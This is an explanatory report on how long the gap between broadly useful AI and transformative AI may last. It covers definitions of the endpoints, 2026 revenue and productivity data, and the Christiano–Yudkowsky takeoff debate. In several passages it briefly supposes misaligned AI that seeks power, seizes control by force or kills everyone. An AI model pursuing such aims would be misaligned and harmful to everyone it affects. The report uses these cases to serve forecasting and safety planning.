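# How long before transformative AI do broadly useful AI systems arrive?

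## What the question asks and why the answer matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) can be worth paying for even if it can't do most of the work people do. It can draft contracts, fix software and answer customers while people still run firms, laboratories and ministries. Many researchers also expect transformative AI, whose effects would be as large as those of the industrial revolution. The question is how many years before transformative AI broadly useful AI arrives.

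The gap between broadly useful AI and transformative AI determines how long governments and researchers have to learn from the first before the second arrives. If AI took thirty years to remake the economy after broadly useful systems went on sale, parliaments would have time to pass laws on AI, find out what was wrong with them and pass better ones, and economists would have three decades of figures on wages and output. If it took three years, the same government might still be in office, and official statistics would barely have begun to show a change.

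### The terms

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because applying that definition takes a good deal of judgement, Karnofsky added a more specific test, which AI can pass in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or AI-based surveillance or weaponry could become powerful enough to drive the transition directly. AI could therefore be transformative without having feelings or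 matching people at everything. For example, a system that could only do science would qualify if it did so well enough to multiply the pace of discovery.

People routinely take "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than Karnofsky does, who uses it for AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, put part of the blame on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any produced by the Black Death, the world wars, or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, instead call AI on the scale of electricity "transformative"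 and reserve "radically transformative" for the scale of the industrial revolution. This report uses Karnofsky's definition because the question is about the gap between those two scales.

An intermediate system is AI that is useful across many kinds of work and sells widely, but cannot do most human work unaided. Chess programs and scanners that only find tumours are too narrow to qualify, and laboratory demonstrations do not qualify because they are not widely sold. In breadth, intermediate systems are close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer.

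Economists' older category of general-purpose technology bears on both broadly useful and transformative AI. A general-purpose technology is used in most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors as likely examples. The last criterion means that research in the industries using the technology becomes more productive as the technology improves. A cheap, small electric motor, for example, makes it worthwhile to design a washing machine. A recent economic survey, *AI and the Economy* (2026), concludes that AI meets all three criteria. That is plausible, but the category has no clear boundary, because most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) point out in *General Purpose Technologies*.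 A technology can also belong to the category without being transformative. Electricity is on everyone's list, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity alone did not change the nature of civilisation as the agricultural revolution did.

Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited influence to AI with overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent recently. A takeoff that is slow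 in Christiano's sense could therefore be over within a decade, which counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may expect quite different futures, so it is safer to give the length in years.

### What AI can do and what it has done

The interval can be defined in two ways, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. The capability gap is the time from AI that can do a modest share of cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all of it. For example, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The impact gap is the time from AI's first clear effect on the whole economy to a transformative effect. Davidson's fuller *Takeoff speeds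 report* distinguishes the two gaps because either can be longer.

In a hypothetical case, the best AI systems can do a fifth of the cognitive work in the economy in year 0 and nearly all of it by year 3, so the capability gap is three years. But medical regulators require a doctor to sign every diagnosis, courts and banks have similar rules, and a system that can design a house in a minute still cannot pour the concrete. The first clear effect on total output comes in year 2, but the economy does not change on the scale of the industrial revolution until year 32, after the rules have loosened one by one and robots and power stations have multiplied. The impact gap is therefore thirty years. A finance minister who looked only at growth figures in year 10 would see a modest boom and might well conclude that AI was a modest technology, even though machines able to do nearly all cognitive work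 had existed for seven years.

The impact gap can also be the shorter of the two, if firms take up advanced systems faster than they took up crude ones and effects that lagged at first catch up. In Davidson's extreme version, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system with aims of its own seizes control by force, so there is hardly an impact gap at all. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a less dramatic mechanism, in which AI grows at a steady rate but barely affects the national accounts at first and then raises growth sharply. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else stays constant. AI adds less than one percentage point to growth in the fourth year, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good year, and about 34 points in the tenth.

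Forecasters talk past one another because they are predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates three: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its effects. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

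### What depends on the length

The most direct benefit of a long gap is that researchers can study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones in structure and behaviour but cannot yet do great harm. This would help alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and Davidson expects such research to be especially valuable at that stage. Accidents and near misses during those years could also convince people outside the field that the risk is real. In a short takeoff, there is less time to respond to such evidence, and fewer people are paying attention when it appears.

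The length of the gap matters because laws and careers take time to change. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under uncertainty, lists projects that produce results only after some years, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate and rising through the ranks of a government department; a book takes about five years from plan to influence. Whole categories of action make sense if the gap is long but are nearly useless if it is short. Timing also matters for workers. After earlier general-purpose technologies, entrepreneurs found new uses for the labour that machines had freed, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone worry that a rapid rise of AI could make that harder.

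How useful economic data are for estimating the gap between broadly useful and transformative AI depends on how long the gap is. If useful systems spread for decades before transformative ones arrive, productivity and wage figures will show the change coming, but if the gap is short, they may not show it until afterwards. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. Sarma and colleagues argue that policy on jobs and education can reasonably respond to observed economic effects, but safety and security measures have to respond to capabilities, since a system can be dangerous before many people use it.

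The length of the gap between broadly useful AI and transformative AI also affects who ends up with power. A longer gap gives rivals and other countries more time to catch up with whoever is ahead, which leaves more serious contenders and lowers the chance that one of them gains an advantage large enough to dominate everyone else.

A long gap also has drawbacks. It gives weaker AI time to upset the balance between countries, or between attackers and defenders in computer security, so a plan made for today's world may not fit the one in which it is needed. In Davidson's model, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a slower takeoff also goes with an earlier arrival, because weaker systems do more to speed up research. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the case that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so an earlier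 arrival might be worth accepting in exchange for a slower takeoff. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to do virtually every cognitive task that people can.) The case seems sound only to the extent that governments and laboratories make use of the extra years.

### Two expectations

Christiano (2018), in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, wrote that the disagreement about takeoff is mostly about what happens before powerful AGI exists. One side expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then, because a rougher version of an invention usually comes first and is nearly as useful. The other side expects weaker systems to matter comparatively little until AI crosses some threshold, just as the abilities of chimpanzees gave little hint of what humans would do.

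Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of sudden change, debated this in a series of written exchanges that began in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes both views. In the gradual view, investment and ability rise together without large jumps, and by the time AGI arrives the world already looks strange after several years of extraordinary growth. In the sudden view, AGI arrives as a phase change. Christiano, who holds the gradual view, thought the difference mattered because some people were planning for a world already in upheaval, while others were planning for one that looked much like 2018 except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage.

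### December 2026

Much of this debate took place when broadly useful AI was still a prediction. Such systems now exist, and their developers' revenue shows that they are useful to customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, were together taking in revenue at a rate of about $105 billion a year by August 2026. That total counted OpenAI at a little over $40 billion, so it does not depend on the much higher figure for the company that *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected to $50 billion in October.

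The systems on sale also cannot do most human work unaided. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began. Eight months later Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 16.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The index covers 240 projects, many of them in visual design, so this figure is not the share of all work that AI can do. It will also soon be out of date, since the score rose more than sixfold in eight months. It still supports describing these products as intermediate systems.

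The gap has therefore already begun, though people can still argue over which year it started. When it will end is very uncertain. Forethought's essay gives a median date of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad. The essay's 80 per cent interval for the time remaining runs from three years to a hundred.

Answering the question better takes four steps, in order. The first is to define when broadly useful AI and transformative AI count as having arrived, because an estimate of the time between two vague points can't be proven wrong. The second is to estimate that time from the history of earlier technologies, the spread of AI so far and the trend in its capabilities. A range this wide will narrow only as evidence arrives, so the third is to decide what to monitor. The last is to plan, subtracting from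 the time remaining the months or years people need to notice a change, agree on a response and carry it out.

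## Choosing the start and end of the gap

The length of the gap between broadly useful and transformative AI depends on which events are chosen to mark its start and end. Reasonable people can choose different events and get answers decades apart for the same future. Some candidate events are easy to date but not very significant, and some highly significant ones are almost impossible to date.

### Where to start

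The launch of the first mass-market product is the easiest starting point to put a date on. For the current generation of AI, that is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But millions of people can try a product before it does much paid work, so a launch is better evidence of public interest than of usefulness.

A revenue threshold is better in this respect, because customers rarely keep paying for something useless. If the threshold is $100 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had crossed it by August 2026. That figure is arbitrary, though, and they would not yet have crossed a stricter one. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats AI's economic impact as significant once it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output. Revenue differs from added output, since a firm that pays $1,000 for software may gain $10,000 from it or nothing at all. Even so, their $105 billion of revenue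 would mean $5 trillion of added output only if each dollar spent added about $48, an extraordinary return.

In Davidson's own model, the gap starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks by value. If one dollar in fifty of the world's earnings in 2020 came from answering routine email, that task would count for 2 per cent. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and reorganisation would be profitable, and that organisations could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI at the scale needed. An AI that writes excellent work emails has not automated the task if it can write only a million a day and people write a billion. Of the four starts, this one is closest to what people mean by broadly useful AI, but Davidson concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure it yet.

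Official statistics measure national productivity, meaning output per hour worked, but it is hard to tell whether AI caused the first visible change. American business productivity grew at close to its average since the Second World War in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found that productivity in the sector that includes software had grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. Yet Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and thought the recent pickup probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. An economist who studies software firms might therefore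 date the start of the gap to now, while one who studies the whole country would wait.

### Where to stop

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (explained with diagrams in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*), put a number on the comparison with the industrial revolution. Growth in world output rose from about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850, a tenfold increase. By analogy, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. Growth is now 2 to 3 per cent a year, so transformative AI would raise it to 20 to 30 per cent, enough to double the economy about every 2.6 to 3.8 years.

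Cotra's number measures the acceleration of growth rather than its amount. The world economy roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. If the test were the amount of growth, the computer age would already have surpassed the industrial revolution several times over, and transformative technology would already have arrived.

People often forget that Cotra's definition also assumes that the software is used everywhere it would be profitable. Under this definition, transformative AI therefore arrives in the year when software that could speed up growth tenfold first exists, even if laws or habits keep most of it from being used. Waiting for 20 per cent growth to appear in the national accounts puts the end of the gap later.

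A second possible end is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's version includes the thinking involved in manual work. For a plumber, that means looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next, but not turning the wrench. The world could therefore reach this end while robots were still scarce. Convergence Analysis, a research group that plans for AI scenarios, reports that surveys commonly use a threshold of AI matching people at some share of tasks between 80 and 100 per cent. It also describes a Google DeepMind scale on which "competent" AGI only has to outperform half of skilled adults. AI could meet the lower thresholds years before the higher ones, especially if a few kinds of work prove hard to automate.

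A far more extreme choice is to end the gap when world output doubles within a year. Growth that fast would be hard to attribute to anything but AI or some equally powerful invention. But most people who worry about AI would consider this far too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, prefers to end the gap at a point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come before any change in growth.

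### Christiano's doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

If output grows at a rate *g* each year and doubles in *n* years, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. Output must grow by about 9 per cent a year to double in eight years, 19 per cent to double in four, 41 per cent to double in two, and 100 per cent to double in one. At 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes between 23 and 24 years.

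The word "complete" stops the test from being trivial. Suppose the economy stagnates for three years and then doubles in the fourth. Output has doubled over those four years, but only because they include the one-year doubling. To pass the test, the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins.

Two hypothetical growth paths show where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls. On the first, annual growth goes from 3 per cent to 6, 12, 25, 50 and then 100 per cent. Output more than doubles over the four years before the last one (1.06 × 1.12 × 1.25 × 1.50, or about 2.2), so this takeoff is slow, even though it goes from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling in five years. On the second path, growth stays at 3 per cent for two years and then jumps to 11, 33 and 100 per cent. Output rises by a factor of about 1.6 in the four years before the one-year doubling, so this takeoff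 is fast. The dividing line is near the path on which the growth rate multiplies by 2.2 each year.

The test concerns the order of events, so passing it does not determine how long the gap lasts. Davidson recasts the test as a series of ratios, each comparing one doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In 2017 Christiano's best guess was that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settled slightly below 2, and saw more than a 20 per cent chance of a ratio above 8.

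Davidson calculates that the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and that none of the five since 1913 has reached 2. A ratio of 4 would therefore be larger than any in the past nine centuries, though there may have been a ratio of 4 around the agricultural revolution.

The test works less well for people who expect the end to come without an economic boom. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the definition in writing, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds, so no one would ever record a one-year doubling. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as the one-year doubling, and to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. The test correctly classifies this future as fast, but it gives planners nothing to watch for.

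The test can also label steady technical progress "fast" if, as in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, that progress hardly shows in total output until late. The test is a good way to judge whether the economy will already be in upheaval before the most extreme change, which is what Christiano wanted to know, but it is a poor way to judge when the AI systems themselves arrive.

Christiano's test and Cotra's definition also mark different points in time. Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19 per cent a year, just below the 20 per cent at which Cotra's range begins. So if Christiano is right about a slow takeoff, transformative AI in Cotra's sense will probably have arrived by the time the four-year doubling is complete, and the one-year doubling will come afterwards. A forecaster who ends the gap at Cotra's definition would stop counting just as what Christiano calls slow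 takeoff begins.

### Three levels of transformation

Other definitions of the end do not depend on output. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone base theirs on what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources to try. They distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is.

AI is narrowly transformative if it could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. If the gap ends when narrowly transformative AI arrives, it may be very short or already over. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of technology that existed when they wrote could permanently alter policing and privacy through AI surveillance, and war through drone swarms.

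AI is transformative, in their middle sense, if it changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity is a key sign of such a change. But a visible rise in national productivity is also one possible start of the gap, which makes estimates hard to compare. Two economists who agree on the year in which AI lifts productivity across the whole economy could disagree about whether that year marks the start or the end of the gap.

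Only radically transformative AI, their highest level, matches the end of the gap under Karnofsky's definition. We would recognize it by a radical change in the basic measures of human progress and well-being. That end is hard to date because no single invention seems to have produced the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Steam power is the obvious candidate for the industrial revolution, but historians disagree about how much it mattered by itself. Radical change from AI may likewise come from a cluster of systems, with no single launch date.

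The middle and highest levels are easy to confuse. Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, and uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a loose benchmark. Electricity arguably meets the definition but falls far short of the benchmark. A forecaster using only the definition could reasonably place the end of the gap decades earlier than one using only the benchmark.

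### One history, four answers

This invented history counts years from the launch of the first mass-market AI product. In year 4, AI developers' revenue passes $100 billion a year. AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in year 6 and all of them in year 9. In year 10, one government uses AI to gain a military lead that no rival can close, which is a point of no return for everyone else. Hospitals, courts and builders change slowly, so AI has no clear effect on national productivity until year 12. World growth reaches 25 per cent a year in year 20 and stays there until year 26, when output doubles within the year.

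| Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First mass product (year 0) | World output doubles in one year (year 26) | 26 years |
| Revenue of $100 billion a year (year 4) | World growth reaches ten times its old rate (year 20) | 16 years |
| AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks (year 6) | AI able to do all cognitive tasks (year 9) | 3 years |
| First clear effect on national productivity (year 12) | Point of no return (year 10) | Minus 2 years |

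The last gap is negative because the end comes before the start. A government in this world that waited for the productivity figures before acting would be two years too late. Yet the same world comfortably passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, since output doubles between the start of year 20 and the end of year 23.

The second row also depends on how strictly we read Cotra's definition. Suppose the systems of year 9 would have raised growth tenfold if firms had used them wherever it was profitable. By Cotra's wording, transformative AI then arrived in year 9, and the same history has a gap of 5 years instead of 16.

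### Common mistakes

People most often change an endpoint mid-argument when they use the term AGI, which has no settled meaning. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which Cotra edits, described a dispute over the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra was among those who disagreed.

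*Not all short timelines are created equal*, a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, describes how the definition of AGI affects estimates of the gap. People who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean something mild by it, which leaves further to go before radical superintelligence. Their takeoff looks long partly because they measure it from an earlier point. This is harmless if they keep to one definition. But if someone adds the takeoff length from a forecaster with a strict definition to the AGI date from one with a mild definition, the resulting date for the transformation is earlier than either forecaster expects.

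Forecasters' dates for the end of the gap need the same care, because they refer to different events. Forethought cites Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median is 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and the economist Ege Erdil's is 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The different events explain only some of that fifteen-year spread. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, and their medians were still far apart.

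Naming a specific event is clearer than using the umbrella term "AGI". In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner suggests several replacements, including fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. The first could set off very rapid improvement in AI, the second could cause massive and permanent job loss, and the third could let AI dispense with humans altogether.

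The capability gap and the impact gap are also easy to confuse. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that adoption across the economy takes decades, and if so, the two gaps differ enormously. Measuring from a capability to an economic effect is still legitimate, but the result includes both the time AI needs to improve and the time firms need to adopt it. Comparing it with a gap between two capabilities will therefore suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

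Choosing an end that people can recognise only years later is a subtler mistake, because such ends are often the most meaningful. Nobody in 1780 could have known that the industrial revolution had begun. Forethought compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see where the cloud is and plan for it, but as they climb through thickening haze they can't agree on whether they have entered it. A vague end is therefore good enough for planning ahead, but much less useful as a trigger for action, because people will still be arguing about whether it has happened when they need to act. For example, a law that took effect once AI had caused "practically irreversible change" would come into force too late to reverse that change.

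### Matching the endpoints to the decision

The right start and end points depend on what someone has to decide. For decisions about jobs, taxes and public services, a sensible measure is the time between two levels of economic growth. Davidson uses the time from 5 per cent growth in world output to 20 per cent. Growth has recently been about 3 per cent, and its five-year average last exceeded 5 per cent in 1974. Davidson expects people to be struggling to keep up with events at 20 per cent. Growth that only makes up for losses from a war, disaster or recession should not count, because the rebound could be mistaken for the start of the gap.

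For safety and security, capabilities make better endpoints. Davidson, for example, suggests measuring from misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with its makers' aims) that blatantly seeks power to AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if it were misaligned. Safety researchers want to know roughly this interval, because it is the time they would have to study the problem before it became fatal. Someone more worried about weapons might follow *Not all short timelines are created equal* and track how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. That rate matters because a six-month lead in AI would be far more important if it turned into a lead of centuries in weapons.

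Davidson trusts forecasts of capability more than forecasts of economic impact, because the latter need extra assumptions about regulation, scarce equipment and the labour of fitting AI into existing work. But official statistics already measure economic output, and they don't measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. For planning, defining both ends of the gap by capability is the safer default. A society that prepares for a three-year gap wastes some effort if the gap lasts sixteen years, but it may have no chance to correct its mistake if it prepares for sixteen years and gets three. Whichever definitions forecasters choose, they should write down in advance what evidence would show that each end has been reached and how long after the event that evidence would appear.

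## Whether useful systems must come before transformative ones

A laboratory could in principle build transformative AI before weaker AI was much use to anyone, and the gap between useful and transformative AI would then last days. Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" is the best-known argument that this is unlikely, and Yudkowsky is its most persistent critic.

### Christiano's argument

It is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so Christiano infers that someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. He argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. He concludes that earlier systems will have radically changed the world by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

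The second step of Christiano's argument is the one that could fail, because it assumes that somewhat worse AI would still have much of the same effect, which is true of some technologies and not others. A steam engine that burns twice as much coal still pumps water, though it costs more to run, but an aeroplane whose wings produce half the necessary lift can't take off.

Developers have a financial incentive to build the worse version first. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated, the essay argues that if someone could raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum to train an AI that merely transformed the world, because it would have brought in six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that one, and so on back to products that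 barely pay for themselves.

The essay answers several objections by pointing to an intermediate stage. Before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so some AI in between will take an intermediate time. By the time people drop out of a process altogether, they will be adding only a little to it, so their departure won't cause a leap in output.

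Christiano never treated any of this as proof. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the debate.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans are a counterexample. Our brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger, but chimpanzees have far less than a third of our effect on the planet. Alexander adds that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with little effect. If AI follows this pattern, most increases in scale will bring modest gains and one will bring enormous gains.

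The pattern would also leave little time between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI. Humans have evolved separately from chimpanzees for about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. Alexander calculates that the same fraction of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. The comparison is forced, as he admits, but a year would be too short for chimpanzee-level AI to double the world economy.

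Christiano answers that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture. Their daily problems called for little of these skills, so simple changes that would have made them far better engineers could go unused for millions of years. Evolution also doesn't select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even though the group gains a great deal. Fitness, which evolution was selecting for, could therefore change smoothly while technological ability rose sharply. AI developers work on usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects it to rise smoothly.

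Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump immediately. A company that cared about profit would not have missed such a large gain for so long.

Yudkowsky conceded that deliberate work on general ability should change the curve somewhat. But evolution changed relatively few genes between chimpanzees and humans, and humans could chip flint, outwit rivals and eventually build nuclear reactors. He concluded that a small addition to a mind can bring ability in a huge range of fields at once. Developers might find that addition before narrower AI has spread through the economy, even if they are trying hard to make the narrower AI useful.

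In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo split Christiano's answer into two claims. He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI.

Ngo doubted the first claim because culture may have been of little use to animals that copy badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through ten individuals on average before it dies out. At 95 per cent it passes through twenty. A small improvement in copying therefore doubles how long every invention lasts, and further small improvements double it again. If this explains the human leap, it came from the way culture works and would have happened even under steady selection. Ngo thought this about as likely (40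 per cent) as Christiano's explanation (45 per cent).

On the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers overlook things too. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits. Developers also leave the details of a modern network to an automatic procedure, which adjusts the network until it does well on a task they choose. If they choose whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader ability follows, they may miss an important skill for much the same reasons that evolution did.

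*Are there simple changes to chimps*, a reply to Ngo, sensibly points out that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved. The relevant question is whether developers would miss the equivalent changes in AI. They sometimes will, but they have a strong financial reason to look for them, and nothing comparable drove evolution.

Ngo also mentions in a footnote that people can make up for what an AI system lacks. This seems to me a better reason to expect useful AI first than any drawn from evolution.

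An animal has to do everything for itself, so one missing ability can make the rest worthless. But an AI that writes good code and plans badly is still worth paying for if a programmer does the planning.

### Piles, aeroplanes and bombs

Yudkowsky's main objection is that earlier versions of an invention may exist without doing much. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but no earlier nuclear device had much net power output. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Yudkowsky also asks which cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth of its transactions.

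Christiano replied a week later, in a conversation Cotra joined, that the Wright Flyer didn't matter much to the world when it first flew. Engineers had to make aeroplanes far better before they were important, and by then aviation was becoming an industry, with many people making many small improvements. He thinks surprising inventions typically start small, which is also why so few people are working on them, and that progress gets smoother as investment grows.

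The atomic bomb is harder to explain this way, and Christiano called it the outer limit of what looked plausible for AI. But the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. Christiano thought the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to clearly improve destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky answered that someone can always find a measure on which a sudden change looks gradual, and even if destruction per dollar rose steadily, the first bomb would have been no less devastating to the city it hit.

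They had the same trouble with the board game Go. Programs had improved by roughly one stone, a unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. Then the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. Christiano first put AlphaZero about five years ahead of the trend, then about ten after rechecking the numbers. He attributed this large jump to the fact that hardly anyone had spent money on Go before a large laboratory took over from lone programmers. He expected economically important AI to attract far more money, which would leave fewer easy gains for a newcomer.

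Yudkowsky doubts that investors will fund the approach that leads to transformative AI. They might put a trillion dollars into other approaches and neglect that one, so that somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. Christiano's argument holds only if this doesn't happen. History supports him on industries as a whole, but it can't rule out an exception, and Yudkowsky says he expects AGI to be one.

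### Thresholds

The nuclear pile also shows how a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous one. If *k* is below 1, a single starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in all, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold, where a small change turns a process that would peter out into one that runs away.

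Christiano argues that AI will speed up research a little before it speeds it up a lot, and will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He sees no reason to expect AI to contribute almost nothing until the day it can double its own abilities in ten seconds. If an AI could radically improve itself in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier AI would have started the takeoff.

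The formula for the pile partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Output rises before the threshold, tenfold each time *k* covers nine-tenths of the remaining distance to 1, so people have a chance to notice. How long they have depends on how fast *k* is rising, which the formula doesn't specify. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano was tacitly taking "before" to mean five years before, when it could mean five days.

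Christiano also expects fast progress. In the debate he described AI progress with doubling times of 12 months, then 6, then 3. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, any number of doublings will take less than 24 months in total. He also said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to let AI speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day changed their minds.

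Yudkowsky still holds the threshold view. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Probably". They accept that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown along a fairly smooth curve. But they argue that nobody knows which change carried our ancestors over the threshold to general intelligence, and so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold. They suggest that poor long-term memory, or the inability to keep learning, might be holding AI back, and that adding the last missing piece could make everything else work at once.

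By Christiano's reasoning, developers would build and sell an AI with crude memory before one with full memory, since customers would pay for an AI that remembered even some of what they told it. This seems likely because memory is a well-known weakness, but the argument is less reassuring about weaknesses that nobody has identified.

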